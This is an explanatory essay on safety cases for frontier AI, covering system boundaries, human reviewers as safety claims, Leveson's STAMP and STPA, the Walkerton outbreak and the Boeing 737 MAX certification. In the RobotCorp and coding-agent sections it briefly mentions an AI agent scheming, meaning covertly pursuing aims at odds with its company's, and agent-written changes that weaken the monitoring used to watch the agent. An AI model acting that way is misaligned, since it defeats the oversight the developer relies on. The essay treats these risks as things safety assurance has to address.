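# Including users, operators and developer organizations in AI safety cases

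## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to put people inside its boundary?

A safety case sets out an argument, with the evidence behind it, that the risks of using a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting are acceptably low. In nuclear power, rail and the petrochemical industry, regulators read a company's safety case before they grant it a licence to build or operate. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI developers have worked on safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Writers on AI often borrow the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which appears in the glossary entry *Safety Case* in ASEMS, its online guidance. It requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case for one particular use of the system in one particular setting.

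Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Under the older approach, a company showed that a plant was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the change to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of the whole system. A safety case puts the burden on the company to explain why its own system is safe enough, and the reader starts by presuming that it isn't. Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

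### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case has a top-level claim about an outcome, for instance that the chance of a certain harm stays under a certain figure. Smaller claims support that claim, and evidence supports the smaller claims. The evidence can include test results, expert judgements and records of how a company runs its processes. The argument is the reasoning for why the smaller claims, if true, make the larger one true, and why a particular test result bears on the claim above it.

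Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants to use a bought-in AI coding agent to write its product code. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, where "unacceptable" means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The researchers split this claim into harm that involves human malice and harm that doesn't, and assign half of the allowed probability to each. They then divide harm without malice into mistakes and scheming, which here means that the agent intentionally and covertly pursues an aim at odds with the company's.

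Each split needs its own justification. The shares add up only if every route to harm belongs to exactly one branch. The team had not yet tested that rule on routes with mixed causes, or derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. Safety engineers call such a weak point a defeater, meaning a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters against their own draft, which is much more useful to a reviewer than listing none.

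A safety case can easily include claims and evidence but leave out the argument connecting them. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety assurance, criticize a published AI example that uses evidence alone to support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Readers of such a case can see how the model did on some tests, but they have to guess why those results should rule out a new kind of attack.

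### Who writes it, who reviews it and who decides

Buhl and colleagues describe three steps. The developer writes the safety case, typically before a major decision such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company then looks for flaws in it. Finally, the case goes to the decision-maker, which may be the board, senior management or a regulator. Sometimes a regulator also reviews the case. Safety engineers call the person accountable for the risk the risk owner, or duty holder. Design can never remove all risk, and Feakins and colleagues explain that the risk owner either accepts what remains or spends more to reduce it.

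The Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), distinguishes the safety case, which brings together all of a project's safety information, from the report that summarises it. Engineers are supposed to keep the case current from the first design until they scrap the system. Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases mostly fail to cover this whole lifecycle because they rely on tests of a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the argument for its safety.

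Barrett and colleagues worry that a chief executive may rely on a long chain of trust. The executive may trust a chief technology officer, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers, and it is unclear what would justify that chain.

People are involved in every safety case, but whether the case makes any claims about them depends on where its author draws the system boundary. This boundary separates what the case must assure from what it only assumes or leaves out.

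### Four places an element can have

An element can be a piece of software, a machine, a person, a department or a law. If it is inside the boundary, the safety case contains claims about it, and those claims need evidence. RobotCorp's boundary includes the model as the company has configured it (with its tools and permissions), the monitoring of the code the model writes, and the robots' physical safeguards.

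The author may instead assume something about an element and have someone monitor whether the assumption still holds. Where one system depends on another, ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* says the author can record the dependence as an assumption, or argue that system A is safe given that system B is in a certain configuration. Buhl and colleagues add monitoring. If a case estimates how often a model will refuse harmful requests, they want the developer to measure the real rate after release and say in advance what would force a revision.

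The environment is the surroundings that the case describes and takes as given. Barrett and colleagues include the internet, the law, the model as its maker supplied it and, more surprisingly, RobotCorp's corporate functions and the decision-maker. Their scheme has three categories and the one used here has four, because they class as environment everything that the case relies on but does not assure. The finer division is useful because a company can attach an alarm to an assumption about its own staff and reopen the case when the alarm goes off, whereas elements of the environment have no alarm.

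Finally, if an element is out of scope, the safety case supports no conclusion about it. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a safety case that excludes using the model for medical diagnosis. Even then, the developer may have to explain how it will keep people from using the model that way.

Treating an element of a safety case as a claim rather than as background changes how much the author has to prove, but it doesn't change the danger. A careless inspector lets through the same faults either way.

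### Users, operators, overseers and developers

Four groups of people and organizations matter for AI systems: developers, operators, users and overseers. The developer trains a model and decides whether to release it or use it internally. Buhl and colleagues reserve the term "developer" for organizations that design and train complete frontier systems, and exclude companies that build products on top of them. A company that deploys someone else's model in its own product or work is an operator. Users give the deployed system tasks or rely on its output. An overseer is a person expected to monitor, approve, correct or stop the system.

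"Operator" can be confusing because in a nuclear control room or a chemical plant it usually means the person at the controls. In AI, that person is an overseer, and the operator is an organization. International standards divide the roles differently again. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, has organizations work out whether they act as provider, producer or customer.

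The distinction between developer and operator matters in practice. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its model could not cause severe harm through scheming when Google used it internally. Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse the case for RobotCorp, but it did not carry over well, partly because it relied on assumptions about oversight at Google DeepMind, and customers do not get that oversight when they buy the model.

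### The reviewer as an assumption, and then as a claim

A developer might let an AI coding agent change the company's own codebase. An engineer gives the agent a task, the agent writes a change, and a staff member reviews each change before anyone merges it into the code that everyone in the company works from. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses an arrangement of this kind. The company is both developer and operator, the engineer is a user, and the reviewer is an overseer. A bad change might contain an ordinary bug, or it might weaken the monitoring that the company uses to watch the agent.

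The author of the safety case could put the reviewer in any of the four places:

| Place | What the case would contain about the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Assured inside the boundary | A claim that reviewers find and stop harmful changes, with evidence |
| Assumed and monitored | A stated condition, such as "a qualified person reads every change in full", and a named person who checks that it still holds |
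| Environment | A description of the company's review process |
| Out of scope | A note that the case covers the model alone and not what becomes of its changes |

Safety cases often mention the reviewer in a short sentence such as "changes are reviewed". This looks like an assumption, but if nobody monitors whether it holds, the reviewer is in effect treated as part of the environment. The system description in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative sketch similarly mentions an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse "to a member of staff". All the evidence in the sketch concerns what the model can do, so none of it bears on whether that staff member reads the flags or can act on them. This is reasonable in the sketch, because its argument rests on the model's lack of dangerous abilities, but it would be a gap in a case that relied on the staff member to prevent harm.

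The coding-agent case relies on its reviewer, so it needs a human-based safety claim, which is a claim that a person will perform a specified action in time and reliably enough. Saying that "changes are reviewed" is not enough, because that can be true of a company where people click "approve" without reading. The reviewer has to notice a harmful change and stop it before the merge, which depends on several conditions.

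The reviewer needs the skill to recognise the fault, which the company could test by planting faults and counting how many are found. The reviewer also needs enough time, since even a skilled person will miss things when glancing quickly at a long change. The company's own logs could show how long people spend. Workload matters because attention may fade over a day of reviewing. Authority is the easiest requirement to forget. Reviewers who spot a problem protect nobody if they can't hold up the merge or are penalised for doing so. The evidence for authority would be a record of the changes that reviewers blocked and what happened next.

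Barrett and colleagues made a similar conversion with RobotCorp. The case they inherited from Google DeepMind assumed that a company's oversight would work as well against an AI system as against human employees. They dropped this assumption because it specified no quantity and no measurement could count for or against it. They replaced it with a claim about the proportion of harmful changes, planted by testers, that the checks prevent or catch before the merge. They assume an opponent that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, and they require false alarms to stay at a level the development team can tolerate.

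Human review then became one of several claims in that part of the case. Two people review any change that matters for safety. Neither the engineer who gave the agent its task nor the agent's own explanation of the change may influence the first reading. The evidence would come from a trial comparing reviewers who see the agent's explanation with reviewers who do not. The trial would measure how many faults each group catches and whether the catch rate falls as they review more changes. Barrett and colleagues had not run the trial, so the draft specifies what evidence about reviewers is needed but contains none. They also concede that independence protects reviewers from persuasion but does little against faults that the agent has hidden well, so they rely on automated tools for those.

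### One step further out

A reviewer doesn't control the length of the queue or the deadline. A manager decides how many reviewers to employ and when to release, and those decisions largely determine the time and workload on which the claim about the reviewer depends. The trial with planted faults could go perfectly in spring, and by autumn, with the same model and equally skilled reviewers, the manager could have let the agent produce far more code for the same number of people to read.

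The unexamined assumption that the review team has enough staff can be converted into a claim in the same way. The claim is that the manager matches the number of reviewers to the agent's output and delays the release when reviewers fall behind. Staffing records and a history of delayed releases would support this claim. A release that went ahead over reviewers' objections would be a defeater.

The RobotCorp case stops here, because it places corporate functions and the decision-maker in its environment. This is understandable, since the manager may be the person who reads the safety case and decides on it, and it is awkward to ask readers for evidence of their own good judgement. Researchers disagree about how much such evidence matters. Feakins and colleagues read an earlier paper by Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments from a company's organization and culture belong only in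 cases for less capable systems. They suggest instead that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety may depend on the organization around it. Their view seems better for the coding agent, whose output becomes harder to check as it improves, though neither view is based on measurements.

The manager answers to executives who set the budget, and they answer to investors and watch competitors. Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats management as part of the system that has to keep people safe. The reasoning behind the last two steps would also allow a third or a fourth, which leaves open how far the boundary should go and what would count as a good reason to stop. Carlucci and colleagues stop at the edge of the developer's organization, because they expect that including society at large would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.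 Barrett and colleagues found that they could not make a case for the coding agent as first framed. The case became workable after they widened the system to include the software development process and the way the organization learns, and lowered the stakes of the decision from deploying the agent to funding more safety work. They also suggest that reviewers ask of any suspiciously coherent case, "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?" *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds only limited guidance on where to set the boundary for systems assembled from several companies' parts.

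## Why did safety engineers start treating management as part of the system?

Safety engineering developed around machinery, and its older methods explain an accident as a chain of events. A part breaks or a person makes a mistake, which leads to further failures and finally a loss. To break the chain, engineers build stronger parts, add spares, and give staff detailed procedures. They can also calculate the benefit. If each of two pumps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that day is 1 in a million.

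These methods still suit losses caused by broken parts. From the 1970s, however, companies put computers in control of more equipment, and accidents in which every part worked correctly became more important.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (*Safety Science*, 2004) describes one such accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. The programmers were told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, it had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated,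 and its contents escaped into the atmosphere.

A spare computer running the same program would have frozen the controls too. Spares can also add new faults. NASA flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, and every software problem found in the flight tests came from the extra code that managed the two versions.

This complicates certification, because regulators have traditionally judged equipment by combining the failure rates of its components. Software doesn't wear out. A program with a wrong instruction does the wrong thing whenever the circumstances arise, so it has no sensible failure rate to put into the calculation. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that most software-related losses come from errors in the requirements, the statements of what the program should do. People write those requirements and other people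 are supposed to check them, so an engineer who asks why the English reactor overheated ends up asking how the company designs and reviews its plants.

"Human error" has a similar weakness as an explanation. Leveson reports that investigators attribute 70–80% of accidents to it, but she thinks the figure is not very informative, because staff almost never follow written procedures exactly. They take shortcuts to finish their work on time, so after an accident it is easy to find somebody who broke a rule. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The chart identified Rozo as "R", but the computer used "R" for a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the keystroke, including the pilot's haste, the airline's training, the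 mismatch between chart and computer, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each would fully explain the event, so an investigator who wants someone to blame can stop at the pilot.

Leveson also claims that studies have found management's commitment to safety, together with the safety culture, to be the most important factor in accidents. She doesn't cite the studies there, and her case is stronger without the ranking. The Cali investigators needed all seven explanations to prevent a similar accident, and most of them concern decisions by people who were far from the aircraft.

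### How STAMP works

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) starts from the idea that safety is an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole system and comes from how its parts interact. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability by testing it alone, but needs to know what the valve is connected to before judging whether it is safe.

A safety constraint is a condition that the system must always satisfy. At the English reactor, cooling water had to flow whenever catalyst did. This implies a constraint on the software, which must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. In STAMP, an accident happens because a safety constraint was not adequately enforced. The reason may be a broken part, a bad design or a boardroom decision.

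Enforcing constraints takes several levels of control, which engineers draw as a control structure, a map showing who or what controls each process, the actions they use and the feedback they receive. Leveson's general version runs from legislators at the top, through regulators, courts, insurers and industry associations, to company management, then project or site managers, and finally the people and computers that control the equipment. She draws separate, linked hierarchies for developing a system and operating it, because a manufacturer has to tell its customers what it assumed about their use of the product and learn from them what actually happens. Each level constrains the one below through laws, budgets, standards or instructions. Lower levels report back up, and without those reports the levels above can't know whether anyone is following the constraints.

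Every controller in the structure, whether a thermostat or a minister, needs a goal, the ability to act on the process, feedback about the state of the process, and a model of how the process works. Engineers call this model the process model, or the mental model if the controller is a person. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, staff commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had. The valve hadn't moved, and the signal was wired to show only that power had reached it. This false feedback made their mental model wrong, and their next actions made sense to them given that model. A person who supervises automation needs a model of the process and a model of what the automation will do.

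Leveson applies the same scheme to managers, treating their responsibilities as goals, their authority as the actions available to them, and their accountability as partly dependent on feedback. She uses it to analyze the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. The staff were restarting a reactor by warming it with ethylbenzene, which they and the plant's designers believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Shell had procedures for assessing such changes but did not use them effectively. The alarms and pressure swings looked normal to the staff, who turned up the heat because the restart seemed slow. More careful staff with the same mental model might well have done so too.

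### Looking for unsafe control before an accident

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies this model to systems that have not yet had an accident. It has four steps. Analysts first agree with stakeholders on which losses matter and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, identify how each control action could be unsafe, and finally work out scenarios that explain why a controller might act that way.

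A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which the English reactor illustrates:

| How the action is unsafe | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|
| Not given | Catalyst goes in and the computer never increases the cooling water |
| Given wrongly | The computer adds catalyst when the reactor is already too hot |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The computer opens the catalyst valve before the water valve |
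| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The computer stops increasing the water while the reaction still needs cooling |

The accident belongs in the last row. When the analysts turn to scenarios, they have to explain why a computer would stop increasing the water. This should lead them to the rule about freezing the controls, and to ask who wrote it and whether anyone who knew the chemistry reviewed it. Analysts can ask the same questions about a manager who cancels an inspection or approves one too late.

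### Walkerton, May 2000

In May 2000, bacteria from cattle manure entered the drinking water of Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario, Canada. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. O'Connor (2002), who led the public inquiry, set out its findings in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*. Leveson, Daouk and colleagues (2003) used the inquiry's evidence for a STAMP analysis in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Safety Engineering*. Their safety constraint was that the public must not be exposed to contaminated water. Keeping the water clean would meet this constraint, as would public health measures that protect people when the water is contaminated.

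No equipment broke at the plant. Well 5 drew its water from only 5 to 8 metres down, through fractured rock, and 134 mm of rain in five days washed manure into it from a nearby farm, where the farmer had followed accepted practice. The utility added chlorine, but less than the province's guidance required. Some chlorine should remain in the water after treatment, and if this residual disappears, contamination is probably using it up. Well 5 had no continuous monitors for chlorine or cloudiness. They would have sounded an alarm, and O'Connor concludes that they would have prevented the outbreak.

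The utility's staff were supposed to measure the chlorine residual by hand every day. For more than 20 years they skipped it on most days and made up the figures. On 13 May the foreman, Frank Koebel, checked Well 5 without measuring. His brother Stan, the general manager, learned on 17 May that water samples contained *E. coli*. When the local health unit phoned on 19 May to ask about sick children, he said the water was "okay". He was hiding that Well 7 had run without a chlorinator, though the contamination hadn't come from that well. If he had told the truth, the health unit would have advised people to boil their water that day instead of on 21 May, and at least 300 to 400 people would probably have avoided illness.

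O'Connor finds no excuse for this, but he also finds that the brothers did not understand the danger. The staff thought the untreated water was safe and often drank it at the wells, and residents complained about the taste of chlorine. Stan Koebel had received his operating licence based on past experience. In STAMP's terms, the men who controlled the chlorine had a wrong mental model and had stopped collecting the feedback that could have corrected it.

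The elected commissioners who oversaw the utility focused mainly on its finances and knew little about water. In 1998 they received an inspection report that described *E. coli* in treated water and poor monitoring. They accepted Stan Koebel's word that he would fix the problems and never checked whether he had.

The local health unit had stopped getting feedback on water quality without noticing. Until 1996, government laboratories tested the town's water and shared the results with the authorities. The province then left the testing to private companies. According to Leveson and colleagues, the health unit asked the Ministry of the Environment to confirm that it would still be told about bad results, and the ministry did so in writing and at a meeting. The reports never came, and the health unit assumed that the water was fine. Between January and April 2000, a laboratory warned the ministry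 five times about bacteria that suggested surface water was getting in. The ministry telephoned the utility, accepted its assurances and did not tell the local medical officer. In May the utility switched to another laboratory, which considered test results confidential and sent them only to its client, Stan Koebel.

The ministry had approved Well 5 in 1979 without special operating conditions, although people already knew that surface water could contaminate it. By 1992 it routinely attached treatment and monitoring conditions to new approvals but made no effort to revisit the old ones. O'Connor says its inspectors should also have caught the utility's practices. He attributes part of this to the provincial government, whose budget cuts ended the public laboratory service and made the ministry less likely to find the problems. When it ended the service, the government should have passed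 a regulation requiring laboratories to report bad results directly to the ministry and the medical officer. With that rule, the boil-water advice would have gone out by 19 May at the latest, regardless of what Stan Koebel said on the telephone.

If honest and diligent people had replaced the Koebels in April 2000, they would still have had a vulnerable well with no monitor, and a ministry that had never told them they needed one. Yet government representatives argued at the inquiry that Koebel or the utility was solely responsible.

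Walkerton is limited evidence for STAMP. Leveson and colleagues already knew what had gone wrong with the water, and a missing feedback loop is much easier to spot after seven people have died for lack of it. O'Connor also reached most of the same conclusions without STAMP, by questioning 114 witnesses over nine months. STAMP's contribution is that it lets an analyst put a chlorine test and a provincial budget in one diagram and ask the same four questions about whoever controls each. An analyst could have drawn that diagram in 1996, when the laboratories changed hands.

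### Perrow, high-reliability organizations and Reason

Other theorists had already brought organizations into the study of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after Three Mile Island. He argued that accidents are inevitable in technologies that combine interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, with tight coupling, where trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. He also argued that extra safety devices can cause more accidents by adding complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

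Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), object that Perrow classifies whole industries by complexity and coupling. He places aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous category, yet commercial flying has a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. This doesn't refute his claim that accidents are inevitable, since a rare accident can still be inevitable in the long run. Their stronger argument is that engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled a design is. Engineers can also make a system simpler by removing a hazard altogether, for example by using a harmless material.

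Researchers on high-reliability organizations, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had few disasters despite obvious dangers, and credited habits such as attention to small problems, learning from near misses and deference to the people who know the work. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that these were fairly easy cases. Air traffic controllers work with well-understood technology and deliberately wide gaps between aircraft, and a carrier in peacetime can call off flying in bad weather. NASA's Space Shuttle, by contrast, had a list of just over 4,000 critical components and, at any time, over 3,000 waivers that allowed it to fly despite unresolved problems. Managers told to put safety first would still not have known which of the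 3,000 to fix. Both critiques come from the people who developed STAMP, so they are hardly neutral, but this one correctly points out that good habits are hard to apply when nobody fully understands the technology.

James Reason, a psychologist, pictured an organization's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident gets through when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes at the front line, while others are weaknesses that managers and designers introduced long before, so Reason's model includes management too. But readers may treat the slices as independent, like the two pumps. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak in 1984 caused what Leveson calls the worst industrial accident in history, pressure to cut costs had led the plant to switch off the refrigeration, postpone maintenance and reduce the workforce. The same pressure had therefore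 made holes in several slices. STAMP shows the source of that pressure as a controller, which makes the shared cause easier to see.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

The best comparison so far concerns a carbon dioxide removal unit at a fertilizer plant. Jamal and colleagues published it in 2022, and Leveson summarises it. The older method was HAZOP, a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a design and asks what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature departed from its intended value. Before the plant opened, a qualified team carried out a HAZOP that produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing cause, which the HAZOP team had missed, was that the design did not require a supply of seal gas to be cut off when another unit, the methanator, shut down.

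The researchers then gave the same system to an STPA team that knew nothing about the fire and had only information from before the plant opened. Both teams included people with over a decade of industry experience in their method. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and was less familiar with the plant. It identified the causes of the fire and the corrections the company later made. It also found unsafe logic in the automation and untested assumptions about staff behaviour that the HAZOP had not adequately covered. Both methods found ordinary faults such as a blocked valve.

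This result is encouraging, but it comes from one plant, and the choice of system favored STPA. The researchers chose a system where the HAZOP was already known to have missed something important, so STPA could not do worse on the fire. A fairer trial would also include plants where STPA had been used first and an accident followed. In her summary, Leveson does not give the total number of the STPA team's findings or say whether HAZOP caught anything that STPA missed. She does say that very few scientific comparisons exist, and that many of them used simple examples or inexperienced STPA teams.

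One team's success also doesn't show that another team would have drawn the same control structure. Leveson criticizes investigators who use event chains for choosing their own stopping point, but analysts who use her method choose one too. Her Ontario diagram goes up to the federal government, whereas Carlucci and colleagues stopped at the edge of the AI developer. Analysts who include the same organization can also judge it differently. Leveson and colleagues list the delay in the boil-water advice among the health unit's inadequate control actions. O'Connor, whose evidence they used, found that the unit had acted diligently and should not be faulted for the timing, although he agreed that the warning should have reached more people.

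A diagram of the structure at least gives people something specific to dispute. If it has an arrow carrying test results from the laboratory to the health unit, anyone can ask the health unit when the last results arrived. But nobody will think to check an arrow that the analyst forgot to draw. Having two teams draw the structure separately and then compare their diagrams would catch some of these omissions and provide evidence of how far analysts agree. Leveson still lists how well trained analysts can carry out the method among the things that researchers need to compare.

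## What happens when certification assumes people will react in ways they do not?

Aircraft manufacturers have long counted pilots among the defences against equipment failure. If a manufacturer can assume that a trained crew will notice and correct a fault, the fault ranks as less serious, and the manufacturer may build the system to a lower standard. Boeing made this assumption about the 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

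### What the software did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. Pilots call this adjustment trim.

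The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, explains the sequence in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS pushed the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS needed a high reading from only one. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle after they did so, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. A separate pair of cutout switches disconnected the electric trim.

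When the sensor works, its reading falls as the nose drops, and the cycle ends. A sensor stuck at a high value never registers the drop, so MCAS keeps pushing the nose down.

### How an assumed response lowers the severity class

Before certification, a manufacturer lists the ways each function can fail and assigns each failure a severity class. The class determines how rare the failure has to be and how much work the manufacturer must do to prevent it. The usual limits are:

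| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, possibly some serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Boeing classed unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major". It told the NTSB that pilots would readily notice the moving trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier controls, and could then hold the aircraft level. If the stabilizer kept moving, Boeing expected them to recognize a "runaway stabilizer" and follow the existing procedure, which included using the cutout switches. Without those responses, the same fault could destroy the aircraft. The assumption about pilots therefore raised the acceptable frequency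 of the fault by up to a factor of 10,000.

Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, which is acceptable for a major failure, and crews mishandle it one time in ten. That would cause one catastrophe per million hours, a thousand times the limit of one per billion hours. To stay within the limit, crews could mishandle the fault no more than once in 10,000 times. Showing this by experiment with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a mistake. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has a good estimate of the true rate for MCAS, but they show that a "major" classification can depend on an unwritten assumption that pilots will almost never mishandle the fault.

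The class also affects the design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, applies a fail-safe principle to aircraft, under which no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had classed the fault as catastrophic, it could hardly have let one sensor trigger MCAS. After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel with members from nine other aviation authorities and NASA. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) notes that MCAS had no comparison between sensors and no limit on its authority that would have contained a failure.

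JATR also found that the safety assessment had relaxed the requirement for MCAS in some less common flight conditions. An MCAS failure in those conditions counted as hazardous, with a probability limit of 1 in 10 million. The assessment factored in a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions, so the system itself had to meet a limit of only 1 in 10,000. JATR thought that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and should not have been used in this calculation.

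### Four seconds

FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before correcting a fault, to simulate an ordinary crew's delay. The usual allowance is one second to recognize the problem and three to react. According to JATR, manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction for test flights into a design assumption that a pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or a little over one degree in four seconds. Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that much movement easily. On both accident flights, however, MCAS first moved the stabilizer for nine or ten seconds, or about two and a half degrees at that rate.

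JATR could find no studies supporting the four seconds. The three-second allowance dates to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study found that working airline pilots took much longer, even for abnormal events they were expecting, and in FAA studies some private pilots took minutes. The guidance required a manufacturer to justify its recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so nobody had to show that one second was long enough.

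Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabilizer at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would, and pilots responded to the turning trim wheel, the heavier controls and the dropping nose. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement regardless of its cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor. The test therefore left out the other effects a faulty sensor has on the flight deck.

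On the real flights, the false reading set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It also triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the aircraft disagreed. These alerts have their own procedures. Pilots normally respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, but these crews needed to keep it up. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assessment had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response. So the test was poor evidence about the fault that actually occurred, though it might have been good evidence about an isolated stabilizer fault.

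The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes an earlier test scenario in which a Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds to respond, and the outcome was catastrophic. Test pilots know what they are looking for, so this delay should have raised doubts about the assumption that other pilots would respond in four seconds.

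### What the crews did

Three crews encountered the fault, and none of them responded as Boeing had assumed. The first was flying the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. The captain used the cutout switches, turned the electric trim back on, saw the problem return and switched the trim off again, and the crew landed safely. According to the House committee's report, a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the flight deck had recognized what was happening and told the other two what to do.

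The next day's crew had no third pilot. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each activation with the trim switches, but their last few corrections were too small. Boeing had reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would fully restore the trim after each. But a pilot who corrects only part of the movement starts the next activation with the nose already too low, and using the trim switches also makes MCAS act again.

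After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual with a description of the symptoms and instructions to use the cutout switches and leave them off. In March 2019, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. With the electric trim off, pilots can move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand, which JATR explains becomes harder as the aircraft flies faster and further out of trim. The flight data show two brief uses of the electric trim about 32 seconds before impact, suggesting that the crew had turned it back on, and another MCAS activation five seconds later.

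This crew knew the right step, but it could only work if they took it before the airplane was too far out of trim to correct by hand. Boeing's engineering simulator would not have revealed this difficulty. When JATR's members tried the simulator, its trim wheel did not reproduce the real forces.

### Why the assumption survived certification

The 737 MAX was a modified version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and regulators reviewed only the changes and the parts they affected. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the review because they had not changed and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. JATR recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the review and treating the flight and maintenance crews as part of the aircraft system.

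MCAS was originally meant for high speeds, but in March 2016, during development, Boeing extended it to low speeds. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots evaluated the new version in a simulator and that the severity class stayed the same. JATR found no documented safety analysis of any version after the high-speed one. Boeing had already analysed a worst case, in which one angle-of-attack sensor failed completely and the other gave a false reading, and rated it catastrophic, so it saw no need to redo the analysis when it added MCAS. As a result, it never examined what a single false reading could now do.

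The FAA might have noticed this, but it had delegated much of the certification to Boeing staff acting on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such staff, overseen by an FAA office of 45 people. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated that review too. JATR believed the design would probably have become safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS.

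Pilots could not have provided the missing scrutiny, because most did not know that MCAS existed. A draft of the operating manual described it, but Boeing removed the description in early 2016, around the time it extended the software to low speeds. The FAA board that decides what training pilots need was therefore not fully aware of MCAS either.

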